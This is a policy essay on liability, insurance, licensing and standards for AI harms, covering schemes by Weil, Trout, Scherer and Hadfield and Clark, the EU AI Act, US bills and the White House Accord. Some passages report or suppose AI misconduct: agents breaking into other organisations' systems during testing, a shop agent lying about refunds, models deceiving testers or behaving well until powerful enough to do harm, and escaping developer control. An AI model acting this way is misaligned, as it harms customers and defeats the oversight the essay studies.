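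Weil accepts that these are large changes to ask of judges and thinks a legislature is more likely to make them. With a statute, developers would also know about the charge before the first accident, whereas a court can only announce its rule when it decides a case. But a statute can't override the Constitution, so a legislature might have more success if it collected the money as a fee.

### Hiding the warnings

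Suppose the developer trains its model never to deceive patients in drug trials, but doesn't fix whatever made it willing to deceive people. The drug trial then goes smoothly, nobody sues, and the developer avoids paying the $80 billion, but the extinction risk stays at one in a million. The public also loses the warning that deception in the trial would have given.

Weil agrees that this is a real danger and replies that the formula should therefore give heavy weight to elasticity. A developer would then gain little by suppressing harms unrelated to the catastrophic risk, since those harms would carry almost no punitive damages. This is a good answer when some related harms still occur, but if the developer prevents all of them, there is no plaintiff and there are no damages for the formula to multiply.

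The scheme would also work poorly, Weil concedes, if the most likely disasters come without smaller failures first, or if developers expect that they will. Sotala and Yampolskiy feared one such case, in which a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to succeed in doing harm.

### The state as insurer of last resort

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that punitive damages would make developers more careful. Besides the constitutional problem, related harms may be hard to find, and courts' estimates would vary widely and leave out much of what experts know. The signal to developers would also be so indirect that they might spend their money on lawyers rather than safety.

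Trout proposes that the state charge developers before they train a model. Any company training above a set amount of computing power would have to join a government programme and pay a fee for each training run, based on the run's risk. In return, the company would receive protection against catastrophic liability. A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and the probabilities would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers.

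Developers have a reason to understate the danger. Trout's main safeguard is a scoring method called the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, which pays people for answers that are more common than the group predicted. If the experts predict that 15% of them will choose "one in a million" but 30% do, those who chose it earn a bonus. People who sincerely hold a view usually expect it to be more common than others do, so an honest answer has the best chance of being more common than predicted, provided most of the others are honest too. The agency could also ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee, and make independent experts a large majority of the group.

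The fees would help pay for safety research. The government would add money to projects that developers chose to support, and add more when many developers supported the same one. Under the usual formula, the government adds nothing to a single gift of $4 million, but it adds $12 million to four gifts of $1 million, bringing the project's total to $16 million.

This deals with judgment-proofness more directly than Weil's scheme, because the state collects the money whether or not an accident happens. If the state charged the full expected harm, a model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would cost its developer $80 billion before training began, and a company with $2 billion couldn't train it at all. But the state would need the same uncertain estimate of the risk as a jury. If the true risk was one in a billion, the fair fee would be $80 million, and the state would have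 blocked a possibly valuable model by mistake.

Trout acknowledges that a government can't pay anyone after extinction either. For that risk the programme would be a tax, and it would be insurance only for disasters that leave people to compensate. The programme also depends on survey methods that need more testing.

For disasters that people survive, the objection is that taxpayers would bear the losses while developers kept the profits. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises this concern about state-backed compensation in general, and warns that such schemes could encourage carelessness or start a race to weaken regulation. Trout would answer that governments already carry this risk without charging for it, because they can't credibly refuse to help after a disaster. That reply is fair if the fees rise with the danger. If companies lobbied the fees down, the programme would subsidise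 developers, as its critics fear.

### Compulsory insurance

For a loss of $10 billion, private insurance might be enough. Suppose the law requires the factory developer to carry that much cover. To break even, an insurer would charge $100 million without the precaution and $20 million with it. The developer could then save $80 million in premiums by spending $40 million on the precaution, so it would have the same incentive to take it as a company that could pay the $10 billion itself.

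The company wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily, because the precaution and the lower premium together cost $60 million, while going without both costs it only $20 million on average. The law would have to make the insurance a condition of training or releasing the agent.

The incentive also depends on whether the insurer can tell which developers have taken the precaution. If it can't, and charges every developer $60 million, taking the precaution doesn't lower a developer's premium. Insured companies may then take even less care than uninsured ones because the insurer pays for the harm, a problem economists call *moral hazard*.

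Insurers can encourage companies to take care by inspecting them, leaving them to pay the first part of any loss, and refusing to cover careless ones. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers vary their premiums by up to about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports. American insurers also founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the fire hazards of electricity, and its standards gradually became part of building codes.

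Insurers have a mixed record. Trout (2025) lists cases in which they charged too little in order to win customers, or encouraged companies to meet requirements only on paper and hide information. After some hacking incidents, lawyers working with cyber insurers have kept investigators' findings quiet to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Ramakrishnan described the same problem with developers' internal studies, and insurance could make it worse.

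Trout would therefore require insurance only for catastrophes, and only from the few largest developers. Companies already lose customers over small accidents, and ordinary policies mostly cover the damage. The ideal insurer would be a *mutual*, a non-profit that the developers own together, because each member would lose money if another was reckless. The law would also bar developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary, since that would add no independent check.

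Weil would require developers to carry more insurance the more dangerous their model's capabilities are. One advantage is that an insurer, which is more cautious, has to agree before the company goes ahead. The developer that most underestimates the danger will spend the least on safety and may well release first, whereas an insurer that underestimates the danger loses its own money.

But an insurer also has to be able to bear the loss. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) starts from classic conditions for insurability, including that losses happen at random and that the largest possible loss has a limit. AI fits both poorly. If 10,000 shops use the same agent, a bad update could make all of them cheat their customers in the same week, so the insurer can't rely on most shops having no claims that year. The largest policies reach the low billions of dollars, and even a company with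 several has no more than about $20 billion of cover. That would pay for the factory fires but for less than 1% of the damage from a $10 trillion pandemic.

### The nuclear precedent

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when companies wanted to build nuclear power stations but no insurer would cover the worst accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made reactor owners carry insurance and limited what they could owe. The current figures, from Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), are:

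| Part of the damages | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Second layer | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $0.75 billion |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

All claims go to the reactor's owner, even if a supplier or a saboteur caused the accident, and after a severe release the owner gives up most of its legal defences. Victims therefore know whom to sue and don't have to prove carelessness. Other insurance policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents. The first layer is cheap. A site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster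 Relief*.

The second layer gives each owner a reason to care about safety at everyone else's reactors. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* reports that the industry responded through its mutual insurer, which requires members to join an institute that inspects plants and shares good practice. The institute once told a utility's board and the regulator that the utility's two top executives had ignored warnings, which led to their removal.

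The same paper proposes copying much of this for frontier AI. Developers alone would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, and they would have to insure against them. The paper argues that a cap keeps premiums affordable, and that a cap higher than the company's wealth still makes the company pay more than it would in bankruptcy. It also argues that raising the cap far above $200 billion probably wouldn't make anyone more careful.

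Critics call the nuclear cap an unjustified subsidy. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion in public damages, while American owners would owe at most $47.8 billion for a similar accident. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that a cap on liability does not limit the actual harm. Victims could also wait years for the money. The regulation in force in August 2026 (eCFR, *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*) limits each reactor's payments to about $24.7 million a year, so collecting the full second layer would take more than six years.

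The system has also never faced a claim large enough to reach its second layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 produced the most claims, and insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. They advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, but litigation continued until 2003. The regulator that licenses and inspects every reactor may also have done more than insurance to keep the industry safe. Congress passed the Act partly to encourage investment in nuclear power.

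Frontier AI would be harder to fit into this scheme. Ninety-five reactors share the second layer, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. Six of them would have to promise $2.5 billion each to raise $15 billion. Reactors also stay in one place, while copies of a model may run in thousands of businesses, and a developer can't track the copies once it has published the weights. The nuclear scheme suits a few rich developers that keep their most dangerous systems on their own servers much better than it suits the rest of the industry.

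### What insurers cover now

Insurers provide much of today's AI coverage unintentionally. If the shop's agent lied about the faulty heater that burned down a customer's kitchen, the shop's general liability policy might pay, because it covers property damage and never mentions AI. Trout and colleagues call this *silent coverage*, and think it accounts for most of insurers' exposure to AI agents. The insurer hasn't asked about the agent, so the shop pays the same premium whether or not the agent is honest.

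Insurers have begun to remove this cover. Since January 2026, standard wording from the Insurance Services Office has let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and companies including W. R. Berkley and Cincinnati Financial have filed their own exclusions. State regulators have approved over 80% of these forms. The standard definition covers any machine-learning system that can create content, so it doesn't distinguish a program that drafts letters from an agent that runs a shop.

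A few specialist insurers sell policies written for AI, which cover losses from things like false statements by a model, leaked data and copyright claims, with limits of up to $50 million. That would cover the shop's losses in full, but only half of 1% of the losses from the factory fires. Trout (2025) expects nearly all existing policies to exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which would leave most catastrophes uninsured.

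The new policies may also exclude the failures that matter most here. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a fault in one model could lead many businesses to file claims at once. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from such faults for now. The shop would then be covered if it had set up the agent badly, but not if the developer had trained the agent to put profit before honesty. Without detailed logs, the insurer and the shop may not be able to tell which happened.

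Insurance exclusions can still affect behaviour, because a business that bears its own losses has more reason to avoid an unreliable AI agent. In one survey cited by Trout and colleagues, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI for fear of errors. But a small business without insurance may itself be unable to pay damages, which leaves its customers with nobody to compensate them.

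Better cover would require insurers to judge an agent's safety before they have seen many of its failures. Past claims won't help much when the length of task that agents can complete doubles about every four months, by the estimate that Trout and colleagues use. They propose that insurers instead base premiums on tests of each system, repeated at least every quarter, and offer discounts for effective safeguards. They think that with shared data and standards, insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars of cover by 2030. For the largest disasters, they would add a mutual insurer for developers and a government guarantee, both set up before such a disaster happens. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover so abruptly that airlines and builders couldn't meet their lenders' conditions, and the federal government had to intervene.

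## Would licensing keep unsafe systems from being built or released?

The factory developer with only $2 billion had little reason to fear a lawsuit over $10 billion of fire damage. A licensing requirement would constrain it as much as a company that could pay, because an agency could refuse to let the developer release its agent until it had spent the $40 million on training and testing. The agency could act before any fire and without waiting for a neighbour to sue.

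Licensing also moves the burden of proof from victims to the company, which must show the agency that its system is safe enough before going ahead. Under liability, the company can go ahead, and its victims must later show what went wrong. So when nobody knows how dangerous a system is, licensing delays a release that liability would allow.

The delay is worthwhile only if the agency is usually right. Suppose developers submit 100 agents for approval and 10 of them are dangerous. The agency's tests lead it to reject eight of the dangerous ones, but also nine of the 90 safe ones. If one of the two dangerous agents it approved causes a disaster, the public will blame the agency, but few people will miss nine safe products they never saw. Officials therefore have a reason to be too cautious.

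### Permission to train, release or operate

Requiring a licence to train a model can prevent a dangerous one from being built. But the licensing agency has to decide before there is a model to test, so it can judge only the company's plans, such as how much computing power the company will use and how it will contain the model.

A *licence to release* lets the agency examine a finished model. It would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face in July, because OpenAI's agents broke in during an internal test. A *licence to operate* covers a particular use, and the agency can withdraw it later. It might allow the shop's agent to answer questions about deliveries but not to handle refunds. The agency would then have to monitor thousands of shops.

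The United States requires none of these licences for AI models in general, but in June 2026 the government improvised something similar. The Trump administration told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic then took them offline, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (2026) reported that the government used export controls, citing national security, and that Anthropic disabled the models for all customers.

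Egan (2026), a former government lawyer, discusses the order as an "unprecedented" use of these controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Hendrix (2026) treats it as evidence that the country needs a more stable system of regulation in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The episode shows that a government can halt a frontier model within days when the developer runs it on its own servers. It is much weaker evidence on whether officials can pick the right models to halt.

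### Scherer's certification plan

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) proposed a milder scheme that would give developers a reason to seek approval without requiring it. Congress would pass an Artificial Intelligence Development Act with the stated purpose of making AI "safe, secure, susceptible to human control, and aligned with human interests". A new agency would certify systems that met its standards.

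With a certificate, the developer would be liable only if the person harmed could prove negligence. If an uncertified system on the market caused harm, everyone who developed, sold or operated it would be strictly liable, and that liability would be joint and several. The shop's owner would therefore have a reason to ask whether the agent was certified before buying it. If it was uncertified and the law counted a missing refund as harm, the customer could claim the full $80 from the owner, the developer or any reseller between them.

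The factory agent shows how strong this incentive would be. Suppose the agency will certify the agent only if the developer takes the $40 million precaution. Ignoring the cost of certification itself, the developer's expected profit is:

| | Developer that can pay $10 billion | Developer with only $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Certified, with the precaution | $15 million | $15 million |
| Uncertified, with the precaution | −$5 million | $11 million |
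| Uncertified, without the precaution | −$45 million | $35 million |

Scherer's plan uses the threat of liability to bring companies to the agency for certification, so it fails with the same companies that liability fails to deter. The rich developer will seek certification because it would lose money by releasing the agent any other way, while the poorer one will skip both the certificate and the precaution.

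The plan includes a compensation fund. If everyone responsible for a certified system is insolvent, a claimant who has proved negligence can collect from the agency. But the fund doesn't cover uncertified systems, whose makers are more likely to be both careless and unable to pay. Combining the plan with compulsory insurance would close much of this gap. Scherer mentions insurance only as an alternative, along with compulsory approval of the kind the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for medicines. Scherer concedes that such a rigorous approach might be necessary if AI poses a catastrophic risk.

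### What the agency would have to measure

Scherer would have the legislature set broad goals and leave the details to an agency of specialists. The agency's board, appointed by the executive with the legislature's approval, would write the rules after public hearings. The board would also define artificial intelligence, but the legislature would have to ratify the definition because it determines how far the agency's power extends.

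To get a certificate, a developer would give the agency its complete source code, a description of every test environment, the test results, and any other information relevant to safety. The agency would then run its own tests. Scherer suggests that it assess the risk of physical harm, whether the system's goals are aligned, and whether people can control the system.

The source code would reveal less today than Scherer probably expected. A frontier model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, which nobody can understand just by reading them, so the agency would have to rely on testing what the model does. Judging "goal alignment" would also raise again the problem of deciding which values count. Under Scherer's plan, the board would make that decision, and its members may know a great deal about AI but have no special authority on candour or kindness.

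A certificate could be limited to certain settings or safety procedures, and would cover only the version the agency had examined. Suppose a reseller retrains a certified agent to save its customers money, and the agent begins withholding refunds. A court would hold a hearing before trial to determine at what point the product departed from the certified version. The reseller and the shop using the agent would be strictly liable, while the original developer would be liable only for negligence. As a condition of keeping that protection, the agency's rules might require the developer to forbid resellers from modifying the system.

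Developers also have to test systems before they can apply. Scherer would exempt these tests from strict liability if developers followed the agency's containment rules, which might forbid testing on networked computers or on robots that can handle physical objects. Systems already in commercial use a year before the law passed would normally be exempt from licensing, though the agency could create a separate way to review dangerous ones. That exemption made more sense in 2016 than it does now, because today it would cover some of the systems that a legislature would most want to examine.

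### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose making oversight compulsory but letting companies choose who provides it. They first published the idea in 2019. Gillian Hadfield co-wrote the paper on incomplete contracts, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic. They argue that governments are bad at turning laws into technical requirements quickly, and that industry bodies are better at it but aren't accountable to voters for decisions about values.

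Their solution is to divide the work:

- The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions.
- Private regulators show that their methods can achieve that result, and the government licenses them.
- Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator.
- The government audits the private regulators and sets rules to keep them honest and competing.

Suppose the government decides that shops' AI agents may wrongly withhold no more than one refund in 10,000. One private regulator might compare samples of the agents' conversations with bank records, and another might send test customers to return faulty goods. Hadfield and Clark similarly imagine a regulator that uses machine learning to sample banks' transactions. Shops would tend to choose the cheaper service, so regulators would have a reason to invent better methods.

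Private regulators would also have a reason to be lenient, because the companies they regulate are their customers. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this. It probably could for refunds, because with millions of transactions a month, an audit would soon expose a regulator whose clients missed the target.

Judging regulators by their results is harder when the disasters are rare. Suppose a lax regulator lets the annual chance of a catastrophe rise from one in 1,000 to one in 100. There is still about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one, and until one happens, the lax regulator's record will look as good as a strict one's. For such risks, the government would have to judge the regulators' methods directly, which requires much of the expertise it was relying on them to provide. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't work in every situation.

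Their scheme avoids the main weakness of Scherer's, because the developer with $2 billion couldn't opt out. It also lets elected officials set the target, although a target for honesty is much harder to write down than "one refund in 10,000."

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission's AI Office is the nearest existing equivalent to a licensing agency for frontier models. Developers don't need its permission before release, but it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must deal with risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control, harmful manipulation, weapons, and cyberattacks among these risks.

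The AI Office can evaluate a model, with help from independent experts, and request access to it, including its source code (European Commission, *Article 92*). The Commission can then ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, though it may try a "structured dialogue" first (European Commission, *Article 93*).

Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. For a company with sales of $100 billion, that is $3 billion, whereas California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a company just for obstructing it, the lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web. This power could matter a lot. Before it took effect, the EU spent months asking Anthropic to share its Mythos model, and Anthropic agreed in June.

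Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that by early September the Commission had asked several developers, which it didn't name, about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Citing Euronews, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about the summer's intrusions after the AI Office found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The Commission has asked developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments that the models can't break out of.

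*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it sent requests for information and is assessing the replies.

The main legal dispute is about research, which the Act exempts. Both companies' agents broke into other organisations' systems during testing, so some lawyers think the Commission has no power over these incidents. Bloomberg's sources say a company may still have failed in its duty to assess risks, even if those risks arose during internal research.

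If the lawyers are right, the Act doesn't cover the stage at which this summer's harm happened. Some exemption makes sense because developers can't find out whether a system is safe without running it. But Scherer's exemption seems better designed, because it protects only tests that follow the agency's containment rules and still lets victims sue for negligence.

### Anthropic's draft bill

The main proposal before the US Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports. The Commerce Department could suspend or restrict a model's development or deployment after finding in writing that the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to CFO Dive.

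Anthropic's rival draft, which Politico published on October 16, would make it harder to block a model. The danger would have to meet the same thresholds for casualties or damage as in SB 53, and also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and that no other agency could suspend one.

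Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess the companies' models periodically. The companies could pay them, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) points out that this period would start when the assessment was complete, even if the evaluator had noticed the danger earlier.

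The journalist Shakeel Hashim objected that evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic defended the draft's contents as "sensible policies" in a statement quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), but it promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws.

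Bullock's criticism is especially strong because Hadfield and Clark's scheme depends on the government to license and audit the private regulators. Anthropic's draft would create a similar market without the licences.

The requirement to go to court is easier to defend. A judge would make it harder for officials to block a model for political reasons, and Anthropic has an interest in that protection after June's order. But a hearing takes time, and the government would have to make its case about a technology that the company understands better than it does.

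The draft's worst flaw is that its list of dangers is too narrow. For example, an agent that skips safety checks might have a 1% chance of causing fires that do $10 billion of damage. That danger involves no biological weapon, cyberattack or escape, and a court might not call it imminent. The government might therefore be unable to use the law to stop the agent, even though the harm would be ten times the $1 billion threshold.

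| | What the company must do | Who examines the system | How the government can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scherer's plan | Get certified or accept strict liability | A government agency | It can't, but it can refuse a certificate |
| Regulatory markets | Buy oversight from a licensed regulator | The private regulator | Depends on each government's rules |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce large-scale risks | The AI Office and its experts | Ask for restriction, withdrawal or recall |
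| FRONTIER Act | Manage risks, undergo audits and report incidents | Independent auditors | Written finding by the Commerce Department |
| Anthropic's draft | Undergo periodic assessments | Registered evaluators | Court order sought by the Commerce Department |

### Capture, delay and barriers to newcomers

Companies have a strong reason to influence any agency that decides what they may sell. The largest can offer the agency information and expert advice, and offer its staff well-paid jobs. Anthropic has gone further and drafted a law that would regulate it.

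Scherer's answer is an independent agency with enough specialists that one person with eccentric or biased views would have little influence. This helps less if most of the specialists have worked for the same few developers. Hadfield and Clark's competing regulators don't solve the problem either, since a company that wants lenient oversight needs only one lenient regulator. But companies can also lobby for weak liability rules, as the safe harbour bills show, so the danger of capture isn't a reason to prefer liability to licensing.

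Agencies may also be too slow. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and an EU investigation may not open until January. That is much faster than most lawsuits, but a developer can release several new models in that time. Scherer would let the agency change its testing rules immediately and take public comments afterwards. New versions of certified systems would get a quicker review, perhaps like the FDA's review of generic drugs. That comparison is a little optimistic, because a generic drug has the same active ingredient as the original, while a small change in training can alter how a model behaves in situations nobody thought to retest.

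For a newcomer, the cost may matter more than the delay. If certification costs $5 million, a company with $50 million in revenue pays 10% of it, while one with $50 billion pays 0.01%. The FRONTIER Act would therefore vary its requirements with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This makes sense as long as small companies build weaker models, but a small company that builds a dangerous model needs at least as much scrutiny as a large company.

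Scherer's plan lets newcomers skip certification, but as the factory example showed, that option most attracts companies that couldn't pay for the harm they cause. Certification could also help an honest newcomer, because a shopkeeper who has never heard of the company might trust its certified agent as much as one from OpenAI.

### Moving abroad

If one country requires licences, developers may move to another. This matters less if the licence covers release, because a country can require one from anyone who sells there, and a company that moves from California to Singapore still needs customers. The EU's rules already work this way. Developers based elsewhere must appoint a representative in the EU, and Righini noted that being based in the US doesn't exempt a lab from regulation there.

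A company can respond by not selling in the EU. It then loses sales, and Europeans go without the product. Other governments can also object. After the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs, The Next Web reports. The Commission may have to weigh a similar threat before it fines OpenAI or Anthropic.

A licence to train is much easier to escape, because a company can train a model wherever it can find enough computers and then publish the weights for anyone to download. Hadfield and Clark's scheme would reduce the incentive to move abroad. The same private regulator could hold licences in many countries, and governments could accept checks made under each other's rules, so a company would not have to pay for a separate review in each country. But the scheme wouldn't stop a country from requiring no checks in order to attract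 developers.

### Federal law and state rules

Within the United States, the equivalent worry is that each state will make its own rules. So far these rules have been fairly similar. The think tank CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and bills in other states all focus on getting developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. A company can publish one framework for several states at little extra cost, but if each state licensed AI systems, its agency could reach a different decision about the same model.

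This is a good argument for a single federal licence, but most current proposals would override state rules without creating one. Anthropic's draft would override state requirements on outside evaluation, public disclosure and incident reporting, the last two of which are central to the California and New York laws. It would not override laws on child safety and civil rights.

An earlier and much broader draft, the Great American AI Act, runs to 269 pages, according to the American Action Forum, and would give the federal centre that tests AI models a statutory basis and its own funding. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

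Hashim argues in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that, by blocking federal rules, people who want less regulation have encouraged states to go further. Some advocates now want states to accredit auditors and require outside evaluations of models, which would bring state law much closer to licensing.

Congress has moved slowly. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had passed committee since the start of the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating a separate bill, according to Semafor. Cruz said it dealt with catastrophic biological and nuclear threats. A federal law that narrow could leave the country with less protection than before if it also cancelled the states' broader rules. Congress could avoid this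 by overriding a state rule only once an equivalent federal rule was in force.

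## Can tests and standards show whether a system behaves acceptably?

Before a court can find a developer careless, or an agency can refuse it a licence, someone has to define good practice and check whether the developer followed it. Lawmakers often leave the definition to a *technical standard*, a written account of good practice from a standards body, an industry group or an agency. (The legal standards that Kaplow compared with rules, such as a duty to be fair, are much vaguer.) Tests can then show whether a system meets the technical standard. But most AI standards deal with how a company manages itself, and models can behave better in tests than in actual use.

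### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A technical standard gains legal force when a statute, a court or a contract refers to it, not when a committee publishes it.

A statute can give developers who meet a technical standard a *presumption of compliance*. Suppose a law requires AI agents to deal honestly with consumers, and a standards body publishes a test for this. If a developer's agent passes, the regulator must treat the developer as having complied unless there is evidence to the contrary. The EU's AI Act creates this presumption for *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company may comply in some other way, but it must then persuade the regulator without the presumption, which can be expensive enough to make a voluntary standard nearly compulsory.

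American courts more often treat a standard as evidence of reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary documents, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), therefore already carry legal weight. But following common practice is not a complete defence. In 1932 a court found that a tugboat's owner had breached its duty of care because the tug had no working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one. A radio cost little compared with the cargo at stake.

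A safe harbour gives a standard more force because a company that followed it can defeat a claim outright. Under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, reports doubts about giving AI companies such protection. One group warned of "liability-washing", in which a company pays for an outside audit mainly to escape liability. The report describes more support for protecting researchers who test other people's systems in good faith.

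A buyer can write a standard into a contract, as the General Services Administration did with its clause on accuracy and objectivity. A supplier that does not meet it is then in breach, even if nobody has been hurt.

The choice matters a great deal to the shop's customer. Suppose the developer followed a recognised standard, but a $10,000 test that the standard omits would have exposed the lie about refunds. If the standard is only evidence of care, the customer can make the tugboat argument. If it is a safe harbour, the customer loses. If it is a term in the owner's contract with the developer, the owner may have a claim but the customer doesn't.

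### The EU's code of practice

Until harmonised standards exist for general-purpose models, developers can rely on a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs and follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act, while other companies have to show this another way. The code doesn't create a formal presumption of compliance, but the Commission has to consider a company's commitments under it when setting a fine. When the code came out, Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

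That chapter applies to the most advanced models and, unusually for an AI standard, deals directly with a model's tendencies. Developers should consider, among other things, misalignment with human values and "lawlessness", which roughly means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in the same position would have. This is very close to the as-if-human test. Developers must also test their models, guard against models that deceive the testers, and normally bring in independent evaluators.

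But the code doesn't set a maximum amount of lawlessness. Each company decides in its own framework which risks it will accept, then reports to the AI Office on whether the model stays within those limits. California's SB 53 has the same weakness, though the AI Office has stronger powers to challenge what a company writes. The chapter also covers only large-scale risks, so a company could follow it fully and never check whether its model lies about an $80 refund.

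### A certificate for good management

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers how a company manages AI rather than how a model behaves. To get a certificate, a company must have an AI policy, assign responsibility for it, assess the risks and the effects on individuals and society, keep records, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor then checks that the company has these procedures and follows them.

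Testing is part of the system, but the company chooses the tests and decides what counts as passing. The shop agent's developer could therefore get a certificate with a well-documented policy of accepting any agent that pays 95% of refunds. Engineers make a similar criticism of an older quality management standard, under which a factory could be certified even if its life jackets didn't float, as long as they were all equally bad.

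The certificate still has some value. If the agent cheats customers, the records may show who knew and what they did about it, which claimants in negligence cases struggle to find out. A company that has to write down how its product affects strangers may also notice effects it would have missed. But a safe harbour based on the certificate alone would protect a company that made bad decisions, as long as it documented them properly.

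### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers of checks. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent them from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

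The Accord had no dates at first. On December 3 the companies agreed to several, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

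The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls are meant to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas". The reported terms don't specify what level of misbehaviour would count as failing. As Stan points out, they also don't set a date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor.

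| | Model's behaviour | Company's procedures | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety chapter | Tendencies such as deception, lawlessness and resistance to control | Risk framework, reports on models and incidents, assigned responsibilities | A recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only what the company chooses to test | Policy, risk and impact assessments, audits, management reviews | Evidence of care, a contract term or part of a safe harbour |
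| White House Accord | Alignment, and unintended access to other systems | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | None directly |

The administration has not announced any way to enforce the Accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding". The Accord's text leaves room for later laws or regulations. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the agreement only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks described it as the companies "accepting responsibility".

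In 2023 seven companies made similar voluntary commitments to President Biden that included outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller noted that these didn't specify who would audit the systems or hold the companies accountable. The new deadlines are an improvement because anyone can check in January whether six auditors have been hired.

The Accord might also gain legal force indirectly. If a company tells customers that an outside auditor monitors its models but never hires one, a consumer protection agency could treat that as deception. The eight states suing OpenAI already rely on its public statements. Once six leading developers have outside auditors, a court might consider a seventh careless for not having one. Federal enforcement looks less likely. Duball observes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims, when he listed the agencies that would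 deal with harmful uses of AI.

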